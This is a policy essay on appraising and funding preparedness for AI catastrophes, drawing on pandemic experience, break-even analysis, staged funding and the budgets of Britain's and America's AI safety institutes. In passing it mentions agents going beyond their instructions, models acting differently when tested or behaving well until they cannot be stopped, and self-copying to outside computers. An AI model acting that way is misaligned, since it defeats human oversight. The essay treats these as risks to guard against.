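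The 2026 incidents are warning shots for some AI catastrophes but not others. They show that agents will go well beyond their instructions to finish a task, which is good evidence about accidents but much weaker evidence about a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it. As an illustration, suppose that accidents, misuse and loss of control are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, and that warnings would precede 95% of catastrophes from accidents, 80% from misuse and 40% from loss of control. A warning would then come first in about 72% of catastrophes, well short of the 93% needed to justify waiting in the worked example.

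An appraiser should therefore reject waiting when a measure is cheap and would substantially reduce the risk, but waiting can be the best choice when a measure is expensive. Suppose a programme costs 80 and still saves 100, so that acting now costs 180. If warnings precede 70% of catastrophes but late action is only half as effective, waiting costs 189. But if the government first spends 5 on legal powers, plans and trained staff so that late action is fully effective, waiting costs 159 and is the best choice. A long compulsory halt to AI development might be such a measure.

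Waiting for a warning only works if officials decide beforehand what will count as one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no agreement on the best signs of a coming loss of control and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. An appraisal that recommends waiting should name the event that would end the wait, the official who would declare it and the money that would then be released. It should also explain why the incidents of 2026 did not qualify. If it can't, its recommendation probably repeats what most governments did after SARS.

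## Estimating what a safety programme achieves and whether it pays

An appraiser who decides against waiting still has to estimate how much a programme would reduce the probability of a catastrophe or the loss from one. This is usually the hardest number to estimate, and officials are tempted to replace it with something easier to count, such as plans written or laboratories built. A well-known pandemic index relied on such indicators shortly before COVID-19.

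### The Global Health Security Index

In October 2019 two American research organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for an outbreak. They ranked the United States first and Britain second. Both countries went on to have some of the highest Covid-19 death rates in the rich world, while New Zealand, ranked 35th, had hardly any deaths in the first year of the pandemic.

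Researchers soon compared the scores with countries' COVID-19 outcomes. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that neither the index nor the World Health Organization's evaluation was correlated with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reached a similar conclusion for the OECD's mostly rich members. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, the index failed most of the published tests, and in several, countries with higher scores had higher death rates.

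Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, defends the index by following the major EU countries and Britain over a longer period. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores did tend to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. The correlation between scores and the share of known cases that ended in death was stronger, at −0.74.

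This defence is partly convincing. Early death counts depended heavily on where the virus arrived first, so the critics of 2020 judged too soon. But Goldschmidt compared fewer than 30 countries, and the result depended on the date. Several western European countries with high scores suffered badly in the first wave, while much of eastern Europe escaped until the autumn. That timing could have reversed the correlation even if preparedness made no difference.

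Even from a strong correlation between scores and outcomes, a finance ministry couldn't infer that raising its country's score would save lives, because rich countries tend to score well and have other advantages in a pandemic. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* treats a later edition of the index as a measure of a country's baseline capacity, not of its response during a pandemic. Britain had laboratories and expert epidemiologists in early 2020, but it gave up on contact tracing in March.

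The nearest equivalents for AI are counts of safety policies published, evaluations completed and staff hired. A developer could do well on all three and still release a dangerous model under commercial pressure. Such counts can show that a programme spent its money as promised, but an appraiser should not record them as benefits.

### Tracing the effect of vaccine factories

An appraiser can trace the effect of some preparedness spending step by step. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) appraises a programme to build vaccine factories and secure supplies of ingredients before the next pandemic. The programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year after that, and would provide enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world's people against a new virus within six months.

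Glennerster and colleagues first estimated how often pandemics of different severities occur, and the deaths, lost output and lost education each would cause. They then compared building vaccine factories now with waiting until a pandemic arrives, so they credited the programme only with the harm that faster vaccination would avoid. They put the expected gain, after subtracting costs, at more than $500 billion. If the United States paid for a smaller programme on its own, it would gain more than $60 billion.

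By a rough calculation, the programme would still break even if pandemics were only a third as frequent as estimated, or if the factories prevented only a third as much harm. At a discount rate of 3%, spending $60 billion now and $5 billion a year for ever has a present value of about $227 billion. A net gain of $500 billion therefore implies benefits of about $727 billion, or 3.2 times the cost.

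The estimate is credible mainly because experts can check each step separately. Engineers know roughly how many doses a factory can make in a month, and COVID-19 provided good evidence of the harm that delay causes. BFI's *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2022), which summarises an earlier version of the study, notes that the world took more than two years to produce enough vaccine. By its figures, the pandemic caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths, nearly $14 trillion in lost output and over $10 trillion in lost future wages from disrupted schooling.

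The appraiser also has a fairly clear baseline, because manufacturers have little reason to build this capacity themselves. Glennerster, Che and colleagues say in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that companies often lack sufficient incentives to move fast and build extra capacity. Public money is therefore less likely to replace private money here than in AI safety.

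Even so, scientists might not find a vaccine for the new virus, and factories can fail when a country needs them. The United States had been paying since 2012 to keep emergency capacity at a plant in Baltimore. In 2021 workers there contaminated millions of doses of one COVID-19 vaccine with ingredients from another. An appraiser who counted the plant as capacity without checking whether anyone had tested it at full speed would have made much the same mistake as someone relying on the index.

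### Which AI measures have traceable effects

The effects of AI safety measures are all harder to trace than those of a vaccine factory, but some are easier to trace than others because outsiders can test at least one important step.

| Measure | What a test can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for made-to-order DNA | Share of disguised dangerous orders that suppliers refuse | Whether attackers have another source |
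| Protecting model weights | How long a hired team takes to steal them | Whether a foreign state could do better |
| Monitoring AI agents | Share of planted misbehaviour that monitors catch | Whether monitors would catch a model trying to evade them |
| Emergency shutdown | How long operators take to stop a model in a drill | Whether the model has already copied itself elsewhere |
| Alignment research | Whether a known failure becomes rarer | Whether the fix works on more capable models |

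DNA screening shows how an appraiser can estimate a programme's benefit from test results. Suppose inspectors send suppliers disguised orders for dangerous sequences, and the suppliers refuse 60% of them before a screening programme and 90% afterwards. If each supplier decides independently, the chance that an attacker who tries three suppliers gets an order filled falls from 78% to 27%, a relative reduction of about 65%. If half of all attackers don't need to order DNA, the overall risk falls by only about a third. A 0.2% yearly probability of an AI-assisted attack would then fall to about 0.13%.

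The appraiser could measure the refusal rate but would still have to guess at the attackers' other options. For alignment research, the appraiser would have to guess at nearly every step between the funding and the result. The research may matter more than anything else on the list if it produces a method for controlling very capable systems, but it may produce only papers about models no longer in use.

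Models can supply the missing estimates, but not evidence that they are right. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among improving its AI, doing safety research and serving paying customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting assumption. Reductions this large would justify almost any budget, but they follow from an assumed relationship between computing power and safety. Nobody has measured how much catastrophe risk a thousand extra chips would remove, whereas vaccine manufacturers have measured the output of their factories.

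### Asking what would have to be true

When appraisers can't estimate a programme's effect, they can use break-even analysis to calculate how much the programme would have to reduce a risk for its benefits to equal its costs. American agencies use it for counter-terrorism rules, because they know roughly what a rule will cost but not how many attacks it will stop.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have applied this approach to AI at least twice. In October 2025, RAND published Jackson and Frelinger's *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, which it describes as exploring "what must be true" for the benefits of preventing, limiting or responding to AI risks to justify the costs. Jackson and Frelinger based their scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. Jackson says the costs in these scenarios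 range from millions of dollars to billions or more.

A March 2026 study applied break-even analysis to a major national investment in research on making AI trustworthy. It examined whether the investment could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to a description on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026). Using a range is sensible because a single break-even figure can look like a finding when it mostly reflects the size of the loss the analyst chose.

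The test is demanding for programmes aimed at survivable accidents. If each incident costs $1 billion, a $10 billion programme would have to prevent ten of them to break even. An appraiser could check whether that is realistic against the record of incidents so far. The test is much easier to pass when a programme is aimed at catastrophes.

### A worked appraisal

Suppose the United States is considering a one-off $10 billion programme to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe over the next ten years. The basic calculation is:

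required reduction in probability = cost ÷ loss

If the catastrophe is human extinction, the loss to Americans alive today is 340 million lives at $10 million each, or $3,400 trillion. The programme breaks even if it reduces the probability of extinction by about 3 in a million, which saves about 1,000 lives on average. That reduction in risk is small enough for the usual value per life to apply.

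If the catastrophe is instead survivable and costs $16 trillion, about as much as COVID-19 was expected to cost the United States, the programme has to reduce the probability of the catastrophe by about 6 in 10,000.

The appraiser then allows for forgone benefits and for the offset, *o*:

required reduction = (cost + forgone benefits) ÷ ((1 − *o*) × loss)

The result is the reduction the programme must be designed to achieve, before allowing for how developers and their rivals respond to it. Suppose the programme delays some useful products, at a cost of $30 billion, and those responses offset half its effect.

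| What the appraiser counts | Required cut in the chance of extinction | Required cut in the chance of a $16 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| The $10 billion cost | 3 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |
| Also $30 billion of forgone benefits | 12 in a million | 25 in 10,000 |
| Also an offset of one half | 24 in a million | 50 in 10,000 |

The two corrections make the required reduction in risk eight times as large, but it still looks small for extinction. The programme has to remove about 1/400 of the risk if the risk over the decade is 1%, and about 1/20 if it is 0.05%, which is roughly what the superforecasters' estimate implies.

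For the $16 trillion loss, the corrections can determine whether the programme pays for itself. If such a loss has a 5% chance of happening in the next ten years, the programme has to remove a tenth of the risk to break even, which a good programme might do. If the chance is 1%, it has to remove half. Below 0.5%, even eliminating the risk would not be enough to break even on this loss alone.

Forgone benefits could be much larger than $30 billion. The economist Justin Wolfers (2026), in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, argues that Americans should become more comfortable with losing their bet on AI, and points out that the whole investment amounts to only a year or two of economic growth. At 2% growth, two years' worth is about $1.2 trillion. Cutting the chance of extinction by about 0.035 percentage points would justify losing that much, but if the catastrophe would instead cost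 $16 trillion, its chance would have to fall by 7.5 points. The argument for strict guardrails therefore depends heavily on extinction being a real possibility. The amount invested is also a poor guide to what society would give up, since investors hope AI will be worth far more than they have put in.

### Why almost any programme passes

The required reduction in the chance of extinction, 3 in a million, is too small for anyone to tell whether a programme has achieved it. If the government instead spent the $10 billion on sending every household leaflets about AI safety, the leaflets would need to achieve the same reduction, and nobody could prove that they hadn't. When the loss is this large, we can't use the test to tell a good programme from a poor one.

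Economists sometimes move too quickly from the size of the risk to the case for spending. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes Charles Jones as saying that even a 1% risk would justify actions that are "economically large and meaningful". That fairly describes what people should be willing to pay for a programme that works, but a larger loss doesn't make Jones's guess about how effective a programme would be more reliable.

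Pandemic spending after COVID-19 had the same problem. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed a pandemic plan costing about $65 billion, and critics complained that it was short on analysis. If a $16 trillion pandemic came every 20 years, the average cost would be $800 billion a year, so $65 billion over several years looks cheap. But this comparison doesn't show whether the money should go to vaccines, tests or better ventilation, or whether half of it would achieve almost as much.

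A programme could also increase the risk. Research that makes AI systems easier to control may make them more profitable, and so bring more dangerous systems sooner. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a programme cuts the risk of extinction by 20 in a million and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected reduction is 4 in a million, and the programme just passes. If the chance of success is 55%, the expected reduction is 2 in a million and the programme fails. No one can judge most research programmes precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

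Failing a break-even test is much more informative than passing one. If a programme could break even only by removing more risk than exists, or by preventing more accidents than are likely to occur, the appraiser can reject it without knowing exactly what it would do. Passing should only lead the appraiser to examine the programme more closely.

### Ranking programmes and judging the last dollar

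An appraiser can learn more by comparing programmes with each other than by comparing each with the size of the catastrophe. The table below uses invented estimates for four programmes that would reduce the same risk of extinction.

| Programme | Cost | Cut in risk, per million | Cost of each one-in-a-million cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | $1 billion | 20 | $50 million |
| Protecting model weights | $4 billion | 40 | $100 million |
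| Monitoring AI agents | $5 billion | 25 | $200 million |
| Broad research programme | $10 billion | 30 | $333 million |

Reducing the risk by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion to Americans, so all four programmes easily pass the break-even test. But a government with $10 billion could fund the first three and reduce the risk by 85 in a million, nearly three times as much as the research programme would. The ranking would be the same even if every estimate of the risk reduction were ten times too high.

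The ranking can still be wrong if some estimates are more inflated than others. People who run a research programme usually estimate its effects themselves, and their estimates are hard to check. The appraiser should at least ask how large an error would change the order. In this example, the research programme would overtake DNA screening only if its effectiveness relative to screening were nearly seven times the estimate.

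A programme that ranks well as a whole can also contain parts that are poor value. Suppose the government could spend another $4 billion on protecting model weights, but this would cut the risk by only a further 8 in a million. The full $8 billion would then cost $167 million for each one-in-a-million cut, which still looks better than monitoring. But the second $4 billion would cost $500 million for the same reduction, more than anything else in the table. The appraiser should therefore divide large programmes into parts and estimate what each additional part would achieve.

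Gan's model is more useful for comparing where a laboratory could find computing power for extra safety work than for its percentages. The laboratory can take it from customers or from research on more capable AI, and the better choice depends on how much finishing the most advanced systems would improve services for customers. If the improvement is above a threshold, the laboratory loses less by taking the computing power from customers, and if it is below, the laboratory should also take some from capability research. The threshold is the same whether the starting risk is 75% or 25%, so in the model two people who disagree about the danger could still agree on where to find the computing power.

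Comparing programmes that address different catastrophes requires a common unit, such as cost per expected life saved or per expected dollar of loss avoided. The capability ratings in the crisis-planning pilot can help to list the options, but they don't provide this unit.

### Paying in stages

Cheap programmes with measurable effects will tend to rank above research, even if research is the only way to deal with a system that resists control. The government can manage this by funding research in stages and continuing the funding only if the research passes a test set in advance.

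Suppose a $10 billion research programme has a 30% chance of working and otherwise achieves nothing. If it works, it cuts the chance of a $16 trillion loss by 0.15 percentage points, which is worth $24 billion. The expected benefit is $7.2 billion, so committing the whole sum would lose $2.8 billion on average.

Now suppose the government first spends $500 million on a two-year trial that passes 80% of working programmes and 20% of useless ones. The programme has a 38% chance of passing, so the expected cost falls to about $4.1 billion. The expected benefit also falls, to about $5.8 billion, because the trial sometimes rejects a programme that would have worked. On average the government gains about $1.7 billion. If the two-year delay reduces the benefit by a fifth, the gain shrinks to about $500 million, but running the trial first is still better than committing everything at once or doing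 nothing.

These gains depend on the trial being hard to pass without a real improvement. Researchers who choose their own test will choose one they expect to pass. For a monitoring programme, an independent group could plant misbehaviour in AI agents without telling the team what to look for, and the government could agree beforehand to stop paying if the team caught less than a set share of it. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so the evaluators should vary the test and try to make it resemble ordinary use.

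Staging works less well when most of the cost comes at the start, as it does with a secure data centre. Researchers also need some confidence that their jobs will last, or the best will go to work for AI developers. The government could guarantee a small core of funding and make the rest conditional on the tests.

### Precaution or costs and benefits

Some critics would reject much of this arithmetic in favour of the precautionary principle, under which a government should guard against serious or irreversible harm without waiting for scientific certainty. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, applies only to "cost-effective measures", so it still allows for economic analysis. Stronger versions would require developers to show that a technology is safe before they use it.

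In practice, the dispute is largely about who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is poor. In a cost-benefit appraisal, the department proposing a safety measure bears it, so ignorance about the measure's effects tends to favour the developer. A strong precautionary rule shifts the burden to the developer, so ignorance about the danger tends to stop the technology.

One precautionary approach is to set a limit on the risk people should have to bear. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that analysts of nuclear systems set such limits during the Cold War, and that governments have not agreed on any for AI. It calls for the public to decide democratically how much harm to human life is acceptable, and disputes the cost-benefit case for weaker limits.

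Britain's workplace safety regulator already combines risk limits with a cost test. It generally treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year to a member of the public as intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, companies must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A 1% chance of extinction per decade is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or ten times the upper limit. The superforecasters' much lower estimate is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is half the upper limit but 50 times the lower one, so this standard would still require developers to do more.

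A limit sets how much risk reduction is enough, so it avoids the problem that every programme passes. But someone still has to estimate the risk. If Carpenter and colleagues are right that analysts cannot list all the possible disasters, a developer can't show that its total risk is below a limit. A government that insisted on proof would in effect be banning advanced AI. That may be the right decision if the danger is great enough, but ministers should then make that decision openly.

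Critics of precaution also point to the benefits people lose when a government refuses a technology. This is a good argument against applying a strict limit to every use of AI, but a much weaker one against spending $10 billion on safety, which causes little delay.

A government can reasonably use both approaches. Limits suit decisions about permission, such as whether a company may train or release a particular model, because the company gains from the risk while everyone bears it. Weighing costs and benefits suits decisions about how to divide a safety budget, where limits don't help. Romanosky and colleagues conclude that comprehensive federal action against catastrophic AI risk is unlikely in the near term, so US officials may only be able to weigh costs and benefits for now.

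### Whether to approve the $10 billion

On these figures, an appraiser should recommend first funding the parts of the programme whose effects outsiders can test, such as DNA screening and protecting model weights, and funding the more speculative research in stages. The appraiser should not recommend committing the whole $10 billion at once, because although the programme would easily break even if extinction is a real possibility, many worse programmes would too.

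Governments would probably repeat both of the mistakes they made with pandemics, and both are easier to make with AI. The index measured real capacities that had at least some connection to outbreaks, while nobody yet knows which features of an AI developer make a catastrophe less likely. The potential losses are also so large that a department could defend almost any funding request with a break-even figure. A finance ministry can guard against this by accepting that figure only if the department also gives its own estimate of what the programme will achieve, the evidence for that estimate, and the result that would lead it to stop the programme.

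## Assigning responsibility and keeping the money

A correct appraisal is worth little if nobody carries out the measure or if the money runs out. The vaccine-factory programme that Glennerster and colleagues appraised would bring benefits worth about 3.2 times its cost, but only if governments paid for its upkeep for ever. If the benefits come evenly and end when the upkeep does, stopping after five years would cut the ratio to about 1.2, and stopping after three would make the programme a net loss. Governments have often failed to keep paying for pandemic preparedness, though appraisals usually assume they will.

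### One department in charge

Britain assigns each emergency to a lead government department, normally the one that handles the subject day to day. That department has to identify the serious risks and make sure someone has planned the response and recovery. For pandemics, the lead is the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC).

Hallett concluded that the model is fundamentally unsuited to emergencies that affect the whole system, and that the government should abolish it for them. NHS Providers (2024), which represents NHS trusts, explains in a briefing on the Inquiry's findings that a single department has little power to coordinate or direct policy across government. A pandemic also disrupts schools, borders and businesses, which the health department (DHSC) does not run. The former Cabinet Office minister Michael Gove told the Inquiry that "too much was asked of DHSC" early on, according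 to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Hallett wanted the Cabinet Office, which sits at the centre of government, to lead instead. It would check other departments' preparations and report any problems to a committee of senior ministers.

The UK government (2025) kept the lead-department model, arguing that the lead department best understands a risk and has the right relationships to deal with it. In a later update, it added that duplicating this work at the centre would make responsibility for planning less clear. These are reasonable arguments for leaving planning to the department with the expertise, but they don't address Hallett's point about power. Although the health department knew far more about viruses than the Cabinet Office did, it could not make the Treasury plan for a lockdown, and the Treasury never did.

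For catastrophic risks, the Cabinet Office now pushes departments to prepare and is expected to lead the response. This is an improvement, but the Cabinet Office and the department may each assume that the other has checked the plans.

| What Hallett recommended in 2024 | What the UK government did |
|---|---|
| One ministerial committee, with the prime minister or deputy in the chair | Set up a committee in July 2024, with a different Cabinet minister in the chair |
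| One group of senior officials | Set up a board that meets monthly |
| Abolish the lead-department model for whole-system emergencies | Refused, but gave the Cabinet Office a larger role |
| Assess a range of scenarios for each risk | Still reviewing this in 2026, with changes due from 2027 |
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Held one in autumn 2025 |
| An independent statutory body for preparedness | Made no commitment in January 2025 |

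The government has mostly carried out the recommendations about meetings and exercises, and resisted those that would move power or bring in outsiders. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* makes a similar criticism. The independent body would have assessed how well prepared the country was, and without it governments largely assess themselves. The UK government records its progress on its own dashboard, and the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) update describes Scotland's progress as "strong".

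The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* also proposes that each government publish a cost-benefit analysis at least every three years, comparing the cost of accepting the major risks with the cost of reducing them. Three years from Hallett's report is July 2027. Such analyses would help appraisers directly. If ministers had to publish one for AI, they would at least have to explain why they had turned down a measure that looked worthwhile.

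### Panic and neglect in figures

After the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001, the US Congress paid for a large expansion of emergency health planning. The main federal grant to state and local health departments for this work fell from about $940 million a year in the early 2000s to about $675 million in 2020. The grant for hospitals fell from about $515 million to $275 million, and both cuts were larger after adjusting for inflation.

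The value of England's pandemic stockpile also fell, from £831 million in 2013 to £506 million in 2019. The American stockpile held about 35 million N95 masks when COVID-19 arrived, or 1% of what health workers and first responders would have needed, and much of it was rotting. These figures come from the economist Alex Tabarrok's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), which the blog Conversable Economist quotes.

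The UK's four governments then rushed to spend £14.9 billion on protective equipment, nearly 30 times what England's whole stockpile had been worth. Britain also opened a huge testing laboratory in Leamington Spa in 2021 and closed it in early 2023. In 2022 it sold an unfinished vaccine manufacturing centre near Oxford to a private company.

By 2025 the United States was quickly cutting pandemic preparedness. In March the Trump administration moved to cancel about $11 billion in pandemic-era health grants, although courts blocked some of the cuts. In August it ended about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the first type ready for use against COVID-19. It also left the White House pandemic office largely unstaffed.

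International funding was also weak. The G20's expert panel had asked for an extra $15 billion a year, but the World Bank's new Pandemic Fund began with about $2 billion in total. In 2025 the World Health Organization's members approved a two-year budget 21% smaller than the one first proposed, after the United States announced that it would leave, which it did in January 2026.

Britain has done better recently. In 2025 it announced about £1 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. In October 2026 it added £65 million for monitoring biological threats and developing medicines against priority pathogens, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AI had given ministers a new reason to fund pandemic preparedness.

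Neglect explains only part of what happened in the United States. The officials who cancelled the mRNA projects remembered the pandemic but distrusted the vaccines, partly because of how the country had argued over them. AI safety could face a similar backlash if voters came to associate it with one party or with an unpopular restriction.

### Why the money drains away

Preventing a disaster wins few votes because voters don't see the damage that was avoided. In a 2009 paper, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal disaster spending. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness beforehand, even though a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Even a politician who knows that preparedness saves money therefore has good reason to wait and pay for relief.

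The department that pays for a measure may also receive little of the benefit. Suppose a health department can spend £100 million on a measure with an expected benefit of £400 million. Of that, £60 million is savings in its own budget, £240 million goes to the rest of Britain and £100 million goes to people abroad. Britain would gain three times what the measure costs, but the department would be £40 million worse off. Officials following the Green Book would count the £240 million and recommend the measure, but the department would still have to find the whole £100 million this year, perhaps by treating fewer patients. The Treasury can solve this part of the problem by paying from a central fund.

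Nobody can do the same for the benefits abroad, because there is no world treasury. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so more than 99% of the lives it would save by reducing extinction risk are in other countries. A small country may find AI safety worth funding for the benefit to its own citizens alone, but every country would prefer that another country pay for it.

### Tabarrok's trust fund

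Tabarrok looks for arrangements that would work with ordinary politicians, since he doesn't expect better ones to solve this. One is a Pandemic Trust Fund holding about $250 billion in US government bonds, which at 3% interest would provide $7.5 billion a year for continuing work. He cites an estimate that taking one vaccine candidate through early trials for each of 11 dangerous viruses would cost $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion, which six months' interest would cover.

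Tabarrok admits that the fund would be something of an accounting fiction. The government would owe the money to itself and would still have to raise the $7.5 billion from taxes or borrowing. But an ordinary programme needs a vote in Congress every year to continue, whereas the fund would continue unless Congress voted to raid it.

Congress has taken money from such funds before. In 2010 it created a permanent fund for public health that was supposed to reach $2 billion a year. Two years later it cut $6.25 billion from the fund over nine years to help pay doctors' fees under Medicare. Social Security's trust fund is much safer because tens of millions of voters receive the payments. Tabarrok accepts that a pandemic fund would waste some money on favours to win support. Without those favours, the fund would probably have nobody to defend it.

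The idea would transfer well to AI institutions. A fund with $2.8 billion in bonds, about 1% of the size of Tabarrok's fund, would yield $84 million a year at 3%, which is one estimate of what the main US testing centre needs. But in a pandemic, a government can also spend the principal on vaccines and masks after the emergency begins. For a permanent loss of human control, almost all the useful spending has to happen before the loss, so the interest would matter far more than the principal.

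### Authority before the emergency

Tabarrok also wants Congress to approve emergency spending in advance. In 2020 airlines already had lobbyists, unions and allies on the relevant congressional committees, and the government spent about $60 billion paying their furloughed staff. Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme, was new and so had no established supporters. It got about $18 billion, though it did far more to end the pandemic.

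The United States had a small reserve in January 2020. The health department could draw on about $105 million for outbreaks without a new vote in Congress, and did so within weeks. The White House asked for more on 24 February, and a law providing $8.3 billion took effect on 6 March. The reserve was available fast enough but was too small, as the new law provided about 80 times as much.

For AI, legal power would often be more useful than money, because money would not guarantee that the owner of rented computers switched off a dangerous model. Money would help more with recovery from an AI-assisted cyber attack, such as restoring hospital records.

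A government could abuse a power to shut down data centres in ways it couldn't abuse a mask budget, such as using it against a critic's company or leaving it in force after the danger had passed. Under the Inquiry's second set of recommendations, emergency regulations would typically expire within two months, and ministers would have to report to the legislature every two months on how they had used their powers. A similar limit would suit an AI shutdown order, provided that a model that was still dangerous couldn't come back online just because parliament was in recess.

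### Tripwires

A tripwire is a public signal that makes it hard for officials to keep waiting. Wastewater monitoring can provide one for pandemics, because infected people shed viral genetic material before they visit a doctor. Tabarrok also recommends prediction markets, in which people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. Neither method requires a minister to decide to look for a threat.

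A signal alone may not prompt action, since many health authorities kept waiting for proof after the early evidence from Wuhan. The tripwire needs to trigger a response automatically, such as the release of money for testing. Britain has partly done this, since the Cabinet Office's plans for catastrophic risks now include trigger points for escalation.

Universities and private companies can measure viruses in wastewater even if a government would prefer not to know, but the best evidence that an AI model is dangerous is usually inside the company that built it. A developer could avoid setting off a tripwire by not running the test or by keeping the result secret. To prevent this, the law would have to require developers to run the tests and publish the results, and give independent evaluators the access they need to check them.

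Prediction markets would work for some AI risks. Traders could bet on whether a model will pass a specified hacking test by June, or whether a company will report a theft of its model weights. They couldn't usefully bet on human extinction, because nobody would be alive to be paid. The price of a bet on reported thefts would fall if traders expected fewer thefts, but also if they thought companies were getting better at hiding them.

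Because false alarms are likely, the first trigger should set off an inexpensive response. For example, if two independent teams found that a model could copy itself to outside computers, the law could require an inspection within days and fund it. A halt to training would need stronger evidence. Setting these responses in law beforehand would make them depend less on political courage, although legislators would still have to pass the law.

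### Britain's AI institute

Governments already have a few institutions that could do this work. AISI receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, according to figures it published before the October 2026 Budget. It researches safeguards and tests leading models before release. AISI is not a regulator, so it relies on developers' cooperation for access to their models and can't block a model.

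The Budget added £120 million for AISI. Spread over three years, that would raise its yearly budget by about 60%, to £106 million. But AISI got less than a third of the £415 million the Treasury listed under AI security. The rest was for biological and cyber defences, including £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The offer is generous, but the lab, a public body with a safety role, will depend on two companies it may one day need to criticise.

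Responsibility for an AI emergency is less clear than the funding. The lead-department system covers the risks in the National Security Risk Assessment, but the public register has no acute entry for loss of control. The government could probably find a department to lead if such an emergency happened, but the system is supposed to settle that beforehand. The government set up AISI within its science and technology department, which also promotes the AI industry.

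A new Cabinet committee could settle this. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), that Andy Burnham would chair a committee on AI. Hallett wanted the prime minister to lead a committee of this kind for emergencies in general. The AI committee's remit is to "unlock the opportunities" of AI as well as manage it safely, so the same ministers will have to weigh growth against caution.

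Committees are also easy to abolish. Britain scrapped its ministerial sub-committee on threats and hazards in July 2019, about six months before COVID-19 reached the country. The new committee would be more useful if, while attention is high, it named a lead department for loss of control and gave AISI a budget that lasts beyond the next election.

### America's AI centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a similar job and far less money. It evaluates models, develops standards and monitors foreign AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, put CAISI's operating budget for fiscal 2026 at $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

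| Amount a year | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Allocation reported in November 2026 |
| $15 million | Operating budget in fiscal 2026, including the loan |
| $20 million | Amount in a House bill for 2027 to 2032 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the centre |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for everything the centre has been asked to do |

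IFP reached $84 million by listing the centre's tasks and pricing the staff and computing power they would need. The tasks account for $52 million, nearly half of it for developing tests and standards. Most of the other $32 million is for support staff, contractors and computing. IFP estimated these costs carefully, but it calls the spending an "exceptional" return on investment without estimating how much risk the work would remove. Congress could reasonably fund the $26 million version first and ask what each further part would add.

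The centre's funding, by contrast, has fallen. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the centre was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. The drop from $15 million probably reflects the end of the loan. The centre, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

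Its ownership is uncertain too. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which had shared its management with two White House officials for months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) then relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Supporters think the move could bring the centre influence and money, while critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings. Outsiders can no longer see those findings, so a tripwire that depended on them would already have failed.

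Congress has made slow progress. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House asked for full funding of the government's AI testing work. A House committee then approved the bill that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million, but Congress has to appropriate the money separately. Six weeks into the fiscal year, which began on 1 October, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft.

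### Richer companies and a more attentive public

Pandemic agencies rarely had a wealthy industry asking Congress to fund them, but OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. This could help protect the centre's budget, as the airlines' lobbying protected theirs. Companies have good reasons to want a respected tester, since its approval would reassure customers, but less reason to want one that can stop a release.

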